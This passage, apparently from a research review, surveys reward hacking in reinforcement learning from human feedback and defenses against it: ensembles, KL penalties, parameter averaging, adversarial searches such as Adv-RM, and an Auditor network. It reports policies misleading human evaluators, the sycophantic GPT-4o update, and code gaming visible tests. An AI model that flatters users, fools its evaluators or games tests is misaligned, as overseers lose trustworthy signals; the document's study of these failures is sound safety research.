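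The study did not test online feedback, because the evaluators' judgments never went back into training. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted 41 of every 100 wrong answers before training and 65 afterward. This suggests that a new reward model fitted to the later judgments would have learned to treat most wrong answers as right, and the problem could have grown with every round. Longer time limits or side-by-side comparisons might have helped evaluators, but the study tested neither.

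### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said can favor agreeable replies. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because several changes were involved, this episode can't be used to measure how much harm the ratings did by themselves.

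Wen's evaluators were mistaken about a fact. The users here made no such mistake, but they may have enjoyed each reply while being worse off after a month of them, and a rating given seconds after reading a reply can't measure that longer-term effect. Before release, the model did well on the ordinary evaluations and users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because users liked it, which it later called the wrong decision.

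People eventually spotted the problem, as hoped in the agenda, but through complaints about a finished product, and the fix was to return to an older model. The ratings collected for training had favored the newer model.

### Giving the evaluator an assistant

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling for tasks that people can't judge alone. A developer first trains agents on narrow tasks that people can evaluate. Those agents then help people evaluate a more capable agent on a broader task, and that agent can help evaluate the next. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and grading each novel would take the user far too long, but assistants could summarize the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and a person can check the results.

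Leike gave a more adversarial version in reply to another comment on Vika's post. One agent proposes a plan, and a second names the plan's largest weakness. The person has to decide only whether the weakness is real and how serious it is. The first agent succeeds if there is a plan that holds up against every weakness the second can find, which in logical notation is

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

where x is the plan, y is a weakness and φ(x, y) means that the person still accepts the plan. For the robot hand, the assistant would only have needed to point out that the fingers were not touching the object.

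The scheme relies on evaluation being easier than doing the task, and on the assistants covering everything that matters. If nobody checks some aspect of the novel, the writing agent may optimize that aspect in any direction. The assistants also learn from reward models, which they can exploit. An assistant rewarded for pointing out weaknesses that people find convincing might make some up. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate from one generation of agents to the next or whether the process could be made to correct itself.

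Leike later co-wrote two papers testing such assistants at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticize summaries. With its help, people found about 50% more flaws. The increase was similar for summaries that other people had written to mislead, which are closer to what an exploiting policy might produce.

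McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did the same for code. Their critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist, so the worry about invented weaknesses was justified. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate by having two language models argue for opposite answers to questions from the same reading test that Wen and colleagues used. Human judges who could not read the passage chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, whereas Wen and colleagues found that training that made a model more persuasive made judges less accurate.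 The obvious difference is that nobody argued the other side in Wen and colleagues' study.

AI assistance can also make people less careful. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI fact-checking assistant. It improved their accuracy overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and the evidence it had found.

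These are mostly tests of how well people judge a fixed set of answers. Judging is harder with online feedback, because the policy keeps training on people's judgments and will find whatever the person and the assistant both miss. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on assisted evaluation had not even tested it on subtle, misleading errors, though Saunders and colleagues had.

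## Do ensembles and other forms of caution stop exploitation?

Online feedback takes up people's time throughout training. Other remedies need few or no new human judgments. The training software can lower scores that appear unreliable, block certain actions, or keep the policy close to its starting point. All of these can work with a frozen reward model, and most tests of them have used one.

### From choosing questions to doubting scores

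In 2017, Christiano and colleagues averaged the scores of their three reward models to get the reward, and chose clips for people to compare by how much the models disagreed. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing clips by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random, and reported that it slowed updates to the reward model. Neither team lowered the reward for behavior on which the models disagreed.

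Leike and colleagues proposed that agents act cautiously when uncertain, although they doubted that the uncertainty estimates available in 2018 could handle unfamiliar inputs. They distinguished irreducible uncertainty, such as when people's answers vary at random, from epistemic uncertainty about which model parameters are correct. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulates. The white cloth is an example of it, because people would agree about the cloth but nobody has asked them.

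### Three ways to combine scores

An ensemble produces several scores for each behavior, and the agent needs one. The simplest rule is to take the mean. A more cautious rule takes the minimum, so that one skeptical model can veto a high score. A third subtracts a multiple of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean:

combined score = mean − λ × variance

The number λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. In this invented example, three reward models score the table-clearing robot, and λ is 0.1.

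| Behavior | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the table | 8, 9, 8 | 8.3 | 8 | 8.3 |
| Drops a cloth over the dirty dishes | 20, 4, 5 | 9.7 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Hides the dirty dishes in a drawer | 14, 13, 15 | 14 | 13 | 13.9 |

When the models' rewards are averaged, both exploits score higher than clearing the table. One badly mistaken model is enough to give the cloth a higher average. The cloth scores lower than clearing the table under the minimum, and also under the variance rule for any λ above 0.025.

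The drawer gets past all three rules because every model overrates it by about the same amount. A λ of 13 would put it just below the cleared table, since its scores vary slightly more. But the same setting would reject a real improvement that scored 10, 11 and 12.

Taking the minimum score rejects even the cloth only if the models' scores are on the same scale. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so one model could give every answer to a question 100 extra points, and the minimum would then never come from that model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

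Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who shifts probability toward the lowest plausible scores but pays a price, β, for departing from what the models suggest. The resulting cautious reward is

cautious reward = −β log(average of exp(−score/β))

This approaches the mean of the scores as β grows and their minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

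The cloth's scores do not look like a bell curve. With β = 1, the formula gives the cloth 4.8, while the variance rule with the matching λ of 0.5 gives −17.1, far below the lowest score from any model. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of variance. With five models, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the finer features of the distribution are even harder to estimate. Their paper is theoretical and has no experiments.

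### Five reward models instead of one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), co-written by David Krueger, who also co-wrote the agenda, was an early test of these rules on language models. It used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and most of the reward models 44 million. Each ensemble had five reward models, which started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

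With best-of-n sampling, the minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimization, even when selecting from 12,500 answers. The mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy. All three still gave a higher final true reward than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy eliminated it with no notable loss of true reward. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as strong, and it significantly reduced the true reward.

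Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the variance rule. This fits the explanation that policies trained on the mean learn to produce answers that some of the models overrate.

The cautious rules still outperformed a single reward model when the reward models were scaled up to 1.3 billion parameters, nearly the size of the policy. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

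These results are strong evidence that ensembles can correct errors specific to one reward model, but weaker evidence about biases in human judgment, because the gold model was again correct by definition.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, obtained less encouraging results on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that were consistent with the article. They used human comparisons for two of these tasks. They suspected that ensembles like those of Coste and colleagues were too uniform because all the members came from the same pretrained model. To test this, they pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

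The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data but often gave their highest scores to different answers. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

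When one reward model selected the highest-scoring answers, the other models gave those answers lower scores. The drop was much larger for models with different pretraining, while models with the same pretraining still tended to overrate the selected answers. Five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model therefore make errors that are far from independent.

The researchers built ensembles of five reward models, either with shared pretraining or with varied pretraining. A larger reward model then compared the Reddit summaries they selected with those of the starting policy. With the 3-billion-parameter models, and with each ensemble averaging its members' scores, the selected summaries won 85.3% of the time on average for single models, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with varied pretraining.

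The methods ranked in the same order under reinforcement learning. The larger model's scores fell most often when policies were trained on a single reward model, and often when they were trained on an ensemble whose members shared pretraining. When the members differed in pretraining, the scores fell only with the smallest reward models. But the larger model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, showed more reward hacking.

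Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how the trained policies wrote, and found five habits that no ensemble had prevented:

- Assistant policies answered with lists about half the time, though only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries became much shorter.
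- News summaries left out numbers, which made them less specific and presumably harder to get wrong.

Every member of the ensembles rewarded longer summaries and lists, just as every model rewarded the behavior in the drawer example. People in the comparisons slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. But lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the data contained no evidence that people liked them.

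Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of ensembles. The members tend to disagree when a small change could reverse the ranking, but they can all be equally confident about inputs far from their training data. Training moves the policy toward such inputs. The 2018 agenda raised the same concern about uncertainty estimates.

The two studies also disagree about which rule is best. Coste and colleagues got their best results with the minimum and the variance rule, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum generally worse. However, Eisenstein and colleagues also found that cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with their smaller models on Reddit summaries. This may explain part of the disagreement, since Coste and colleagues mostly used much smaller reward models and saw the clearest benefit from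 caution when labels were noisy.

### Averaging the models themselves

Running five reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores, which leaves a single model to run. This works because all the models start from the same pretrained network and stay close enough that a blend of two is at least as accurate as the two are on average. Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model.

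Averaging parameters also suppresses quirks that only a few models learn. In a simplified mathematical model, each training run has a probability p of learning to use a feature, such as the length of a summary. Averaging the models' scores gives the feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging their parameters gives it a weight proportional to p², because averaging reduces it in each of two layers. A quirk learned in one run out of ten therefore keeps 10% of its weight when scores are averaged and 1% when parameters are averaged. Neither method reduces the weight of a bias learned in every run.

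Ramé and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries. A language model provided both the preference labels and the final judgments. A policy trained on an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on the best single reward model. As training continued, the score from a separate, larger reward model still collapsed, but later. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak score.

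The comparison with ordinary ensembles is less informative, because limited computing power restricted those to two members. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if all the models relied on length, the averaged model probably would too. Averaging parameters also requires shared pretraining, so their method can't use varied pretraining, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. And because averaging leaves a single model, disagreement between models can no longer be used to measure uncertainty.

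Another way to save computation is to give one network several final layers, each producing its own score. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a model with three such layers achieved about the same true reward as three separate models. The three scores are especially likely to share errors because they come from the same internal representation of the text.

### Newer ways to measure doubt

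Since 2025, researchers have tried to build caution into the reward model or estimate its uncertainty more carefully. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune an ordinary reward model in repeated rounds. In each, best-of-n sampling finds the answers that the current model scores highest. The update then lowers their scores relative to answers from a reference policy, while a second term penalizes the model for contradicting the human comparisons. The fine-tuning minimizes

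(score of selected answers − score of reference answers) + weight × error on the comparisons

The white cloth's score would fall under this procedure because no comparison supports it. The cleared table would still score higher than the forgotten cup because people have compared those two. An excellent new way of clearing tables that appeared in no comparison would lose its high score, as the cloth did. The researchers' guarantee likewise applies only to policies that the comparison data covers.

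On Reddit summaries, best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the ordinary model. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty produced a policy that was far from its starting point but still performed well, whereas Coste and colleagues had needed a small penalty even with an ensemble. This result comes from short summaries and a film-review task, where a policy has fewer ways to go wrong than it would as a general assistant.

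Two papers from 2026 give less weight to uncertain scores during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* modifies GRPO, a common training algorithm that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO treats all scores as equally reliable. The modified version estimates each score's uncertainty and reduces the influence of unreliable ones. In experiments on three preference datasets, it reduced reward hacking compared with standard GRPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* discounts rewards for uncertainty in both the reward model's scores and human preferences.

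The first of these methods uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of its error margins from the mistakes a model makes on held-out data. Its standard guarantee assumes that new inputs resemble the held-out ones. As a policy trains, its answers resemble the held-out data less and less, so the margins may be too narrow when the policy finds an exploit.

*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares several ways of estimating uncertainty, including ensembles and Bayesian methods. Each method gives an answer a range of plausible scores. The paper separates mistakes where the answers' ranges overlap, which indicates uncertainty, from confident mistakes, where they do not. Confident mistakes are dangerous for a cautious agent because they give it no reason to hold back.

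The reward model's size and the pretrained model it started from affected the results most. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose language models and might have done better with models already tuned for reward modeling, so some ensembles may have been weaker than necessary. But the comparison used fixed sets of answers, and the robot arm experiments of Tien and colleagues showed that such tests can reveal little about what happens once a policy trains on the scores.

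The newer results strengthen the case for caution as a way to reduce exploitation, and the work of Xu and colleagues suggests that caution need not keep a policy close to its starting point. The finding that ensembles miss shared errors still stands. An uncertainty estimate can flag answers on which the data is inconclusive, but if the comparisons themselves favor long summaries, a reward model can be well calibrated to people's choices and still confidently overrate length.

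### Blocking actions

Side-constraints rule out an action whatever its reward, so they don't depend on a well-judged score. Leike and colleagues thought side-constraints could work better than penalties, which later rewards can outweigh. They added that errors in the agent's own predictions could make penalties even less reliable, since an agent that overestimates the reward from a forbidden action may take it despite the penalty.

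The agenda describes two ways to enforce such limits. A model trained on human judgments can block individual actions before the agent takes them, or the training algorithm can reject policy updates that would break a limit. Both require people to know what to forbid. Someone who had thought of the white cloth could have forbidden it, but could also have included it in a comparison, which would have taught the reward model to score it correctly. Constraints are more useful when the forbidden act is easy to name but the ways it could earn reward are hard to foresee. For example, a rule against touching the camera covers hanging a photograph in front of the lens, putting a cloth over it, and other tricks that nobody has thought of.

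A learned constraint can have loopholes too, since it comes from the same kind of training as a reward model. But a loophole leads to an exploit only if the reward model also overrates the behavior it allows. Two models that learn from the same people's judgments may well make related mistakes, which would make this protection weaker than if their errors were independent.

### Staying close to the starting policy

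The agenda's ten approaches did not include the KL penalty, which became the standard restraint. It lowers a policy's reward for moving away from its starting point, so a move helps only if it raises predicted reward by more than the penalty. Lambert writes that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback used this penalty as of 2026, while many other restraints had appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next.

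If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under the penalized reward gives each output a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(predicted reward / β)

Suppose the table-clearing robot starts out dropping the cloth once in 1,000 attempts and clears the table the rest of the time. Dropping the cloth has a predicted reward of 15, and clearing the table has a predicted reward of 9. With β = 2, the best policy drops the cloth in about 2% of attempts. With β = 1 the figure is 29%, and with β = 0.5 it is 99%.

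The penalty therefore protects well against small overestimates and exploits that the starting policy almost never produces. A large enough error overcomes it, which is the agenda's argument for constraints over penalties. The penalty also doesn't distinguish exploits from real improvements. If a rare behavior deserved its predicted reward of 15, the penalty would discourage it just as strongly. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly note that developers want a policy to move away from its starting point when the improvement is real.

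A developer could also limit this movement by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues tested whether the penalty does anything more by training policies with penalties of different strengths. They found that the true reward depended only on how far a policy had moved, not on the penalty's strength. A policy that ended up 50 nats from its starting point because of a strong penalty was no better than another policy was at 50 nats, before further training made it worse. Gao and colleagues likened the penalty's effect to early stopping.

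The penalty also widened the gap between predicted and true reward. True reward at a given distance was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalized policies must have gained extra predicted reward without really improving. The researchers set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement learning experiments. Their training algorithm, PPO, already discourages large changes from one update to the next, and this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why.

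The evidence for the penalty is strongest when it is combined with an ensemble. Coste and colleagues found that adding a small penalty to an ensemble removed the remaining overoptimization. Ramé and colleagues found that their averaged reward model worked best with a weaker penalty than a single model needed. When the reward model is more reliable, a policy can move further from its starting point before the scores become misleading, and a light penalty can keep the policy within that range. But Coste and colleagues compared policies after a fixed amount of training, usually 3,000 steps, so a run without the penalty might have done as well if it had been stopped at its peak.

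With the penalty, the true reward levels off instead of peaking and then falling, so a developer doesn't need to stop training at exactly the right moment. The developer still has to choose the strength of the penalty, and can't use the predicted reward to do so, because a weaker penalty lets the predicted reward climb higher whether the policy is improving or exploiting an error.

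## Does searching for a reward model's weaknesses in advance stop exploitation?

Ensembles and KL penalties steer a policy away from doubtful scores, but they leave the errors in the reward model. Online feedback corrects errors only after the agent has begun to exploit them. The 2018 agenda proposed finding them earlier through adversarial training, in which agents search for flaws, and off-policy feedback, in which people evaluate imagined behavior. Leike and colleagues worried that people might not understand the imagined situations and that labeling could cost too much.

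Searching for exploits may take a lot of work because each high score needs a separate judgment of whether it is deserved. By contrast, an attacker who changes a few pixels in a photograph of a cat knows that the right answer is still "cat", so nobody has to check. Leike and colleagues noted that researchers had no general definition of such harmless changes. A table with a cloth over dirty dishes is not equivalent to a clean table, but the reward model's score of 15 doesn't show the difference.

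### Finding rare failures in trained agents

On adversarial testing, the agenda cited *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, which was then anonymous and under review. The paper tested trained agents, not reward models, and failures were easy to recognize because the simulator recorded when a car hit a wall or a humanoid robot fell over.

Random testing can miss rare failures. After training for 300,000 episodes, one humanoid agent fell about once every 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 30,000 random episodes would have a 76% chance of never seeing it fall. A neural network could learn to predict which starting postures lead to falls, but it would need many examples of falls, and this agent produced almost none.

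Uesato and colleagues instead used the training records of earlier versions of the agent, which failed much more often. They trained a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition (the robot's posture or the shape of the race track) and the stage of training. They then drew many starting conditions at random, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

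| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes to find a failure, guided search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

These are medians over five agents, so the last column is not exactly the ratio of the other two. The time savings were smaller because the network also had to be trained, but the search was still 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

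The method can work even if the predicted probabilities are inaccurate. If an early agent falls 1,000 times as often as the finished one from every posture, the network may overestimate every probability by a factor of 1,000 and still rank the most dangerous posture first. But the method assumes that early and finished agents fail in related ways, which is doubtful for reward exploits. For example, a robot too clumsy to handle a cloth would leave no record suggesting that a more skillful version would drop one over the dishes. Simulators also don't identify which high rewards are undeserved.

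### Asking about behavior that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, applied the idea to reward models. Leike and Legg were among the authors. Their method, ReQueST, combines off-policy feedback with a search for flaws:

1. The software records exploration of the environment, in these experiments by random actions, and trains a model to predict what each action leads to.
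2. A search uses this environment model to construct hypothetical behaviors, each designed to be informative in a different way.
3. The user labels every step of these behaviors as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The software retrains the reward model on all the labels so far and returns to step 2, until the user is satisfied with what the reward model scores highly and what it scores poorly.
5. An agent then begins to act, using the environment model to plan and the reward model to score its plans.

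The search constructs four kinds of behavior.

| What the search maximizes | What the user's labels should correct |
|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models | Uncertain scores |
| Predicted reward | Scores that are too high |
| Predicted reward with the sign reversed | Missing examples of unsafe behavior |
| Difference from behavior already labeled | Gaps in the training data |

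Maximizing predicted reward searches directly for reward hacking, because an agent trained on the reward model would pursue the same behavior. If dropping a cloth scores highest, the user sees that behavior before any robot has tried it. This search can also find the drawer exploit, which a search for disagreement would probably miss because every member of the ensemble overrated it by about the same amount.

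A behavior can be informative without being realistic, so the search maximizes

informativeness + λ × log(probability of the behavior under the environment model)

where informativeness is one of the four quantities in the table. A large λ keeps the behavior plausible, while a small one allows stranger situations.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, who labeled behavior according to a known true reward. The tasks were recognizing handwritten digits, navigating a flat map and driving a race car from images. In the baselines, users labeled only what happened in the training environment. The agent there either acted at random or followed the current reward model, roughly as in the work of Christiano and colleagues. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines.

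Training started in the lower left corner of the map, near the goal, and testing started in the upper right, near a trap. ReQueST learned to detect every unsafe position without an agent entering the trap during training. The baselines detected none, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

The map also shows an exploit being corrected. The first demonstrations moved up and to the right to reach the goal, so the reward model predicted higher reward even farther in that direction. The search for high predicted reward therefore proposed positions in the far corner, which the user labeled neutral. After a few more rounds, the search's proposals clustered inside the goal.

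This test favored ReQueST, which could get labels for any point on the map, whereas the baseline agents had to travel to a place before anyone could label it. On the digit and map tasks, when test conditions matched training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

It is also unclear how much the direct search for exploits contributed. On the map, leaving out the reward-maximizing queries didn't hurt performance, presumably because the other queries covered the same positions. In the racing game, leaving out the reward-minimizing queries hurt performance the most.

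The worry about imagined situations proved justified in the racing game, where the search produced image sequences that made no sense, even with a large λ. Reddy and colleagues had to start each sequence from a real image and restrict the search to changes that the environment model could generate. This made the queries easier to understand but limited the search to situations closer to those already recorded.

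### Human raters in a 3D world

The earlier experiment used simulated users, who never misread a video. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which Legg and Leike also co-wrote, repeated it with people. The agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

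Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arenas, with instructions to stay away from danger. Labeling took another 10 hours. For each short clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions in the environment model. Another 200 came from searches for behavior with very high or very low predicted reward.

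This approach led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of those falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case.

The imagined videos were good enough to label but not very clear. Apples flickered in and out of view, and scenes sometimes dissolved into patches of color. Contractors had instructions to draw a zero when they could no longer tell what was happening. Rahtz and colleagues suspected that poor video quality caused most of the reward model's mistakes.

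The agent still found an exploit. The curves rewarded closeness to an apple, so the best strategy would have been to stand next to one forever. The researchers therefore added a hand-written bonus of 100 points, paid whenever the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and then dropped below 0.1 within 15 steps. They expected this to happen when the agent ate an apple and it disappeared. But the agent could also collect the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and looking back, much as the agent in Hero had collected rewards by firing beside a spider.

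The search had maximized only the learned reward, without the bonus, so it did not target this trick. Finding exploits in advance requires searching the complete reward that the agent will use.

The researchers also didn't check the reward model entirely in advance. Its error on held-out curves poorly predicted how well an agent would perform, so they chose its settings by running agents in the actual arena. A developer couldn't safely do this in a dangerous real-world task.

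### Searching for overrated text

The search is easier for language models because any text it produces is text that a policy could write, so it needs no model of the environment. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adv-RM, which uses this to search for answers that a reward model overrates, with another reward model in place of the human judge.

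They trained a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and the judging model scores poorly. Both sets of scores are on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the target scores an answer above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the search receives

target's score − λ × judge's score

and otherwise it receives a much lower reward. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12.

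Suppose λ is 10, the target scores the cloth 3, and the judge scores it −1. The search then receives 3 + 10 = 13 for the cloth. If both models score the drawer 3, the search receives 3 − 30 = −27 for it. The search therefore learns to produce the cloth and avoid the drawer, although both are exploits.

The software keeps an answer only if the gap between the models' scores is unusually large. Without needing human review, it then pairs that answer with a better-than-average ordinary answer and adds the pair to the training data, with the ordinary answer labeled as better.

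This use of disagreement differs from lowering every uncertain score. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement had almost no correlation with quality, as measured by a gold model, for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for answers from the search. Disagreement is therefore better at exposing extreme failures than at ranking ordinary answers.

The search found different flaws in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human reviewers agreed that the answers found by the search were worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively, so automatic labels would sometimes be wrong. The flaws mostly didn't transfer from one reward model to another, which suggests developers can't rely on a shared list of known exploits.

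The researchers added about 1,000 of these comparisons to the training data, retrained the reward model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. In the experiments with a gold model, their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality took longer to decline. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

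A reward model can still have exploits after a search fails to find any. Adv-RM misses errors that both models share, and another search might find exploits that it doesn't. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that a top-ranked public reward model scored some optimized gibberish above answers from GPT-5. That model had not been repaired with Adv-RM, so the result does not show whether the repairs would have helped.

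### Recognizing exploits inside the reward model

An exploit and a good answer can receive the same score from a reward model but produce different activity inside it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this difference to detect exploits that two similar reward models might both miss.

They trained two models against each other while keeping the reward model frozen. The Hacker, a language model, learned to write answers that scored highly and escaped detection. The Auditor, a small neural network, learned to tell from the reward model's internal activations whether an answer deserved its score.

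The Auditor needed examples of both kinds. For deserved scores, the researchers used answers that people had preferred in existing data, and confirmed their quality with separate measures for each task. To pick out likely exploits among the Hacker's answers, the software calculated

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

Here G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscored the one people preferred. C compares two directions in the reward model's activations, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. C is 1 if the directions match and lower if they differ. Suspicion is therefore high when an answer scores very well for reasons unlike those behind people's choices.

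The finished Auditor estimates the probability that an answer is genuine, and the policy then trains on a reduced reward:

adjusted reward = predicted reward × (Auditor's probability)^γ

In one test on high-scoring answers, the Auditor's average probability was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, these probabilities would lower the cleared table's predicted reward from 9 to 7.1 and the cloth's from 15 to 0.7, so the robot would then earn more by clearing the table.

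Beigi and colleagues compared this method with others on three known problems: giving in when a user disagrees with a correct answer, writing too much, and passing visible tests without solving the programming task. The table shows their results for the Llama-3.1-8B model.

| Training method | Sycophancy rate | Average answer length (tokens) | Programs that gamed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
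| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor reduced all three problems the most, and its policy solved slightly more programming tasks than the one trained on the ordinary reward model. Adv-RM did worse. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to its two reward models having learned the same errors from the same data. Retraining on the Hacker's answers worked better than Adv-RM, so part of the Auditor's advantage came from finding exploits that were more relevant.

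With the ordinary reward model, true performance peaked early and then fell on the length task, and it dropped below its starting level on the programming task. With the Auditor, the predicted reward rose more slowly from about the point where the decline had begun, while true performance kept improving or at least kept pace with the predicted reward. These curves don't provide a figure comparable to Adv-RM's two to three times as many useful steps.

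Across the three language models tested, 16% to 22% of programs still gamed the tests, compared with about 4% before reinforcement learning. The Auditor is also poor at detecting unfamiliar kinds of exploit. Versions trained only on sycophancy or length scored 0.58 and 0.55 at detecting programming exploits, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually learn to exploit a retrained reward model, whereas the Auditor checks every answer. But the Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains, so the policy could learn to exploit its mistakes too. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to resist this because the Hacker had already tried hard to evade it. In their survey, however, Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop the same blind spots.

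### Did the feared data cost materialize?

Adv-RM needed no new human labels, so the language model experiments avoided the labeling burden raised as a concern in the agenda. Its best results came from adding about 1,000 comparisons. Adding more made the policies worse, possibly because the examples were too similar. However, Adv-RM tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 hours on Nvidia A100 chips.

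Labeling also took little effort in the 3D arena, where performance stopped improving after about 250 of the 700 curves. Exploration took sixteen times as long as labeling because the environment model needed examples from every part of the arena. Rahtz and colleagues warn that exploration could be much more demanding for a task like flying a helicopter, which only a few experts can do safely.

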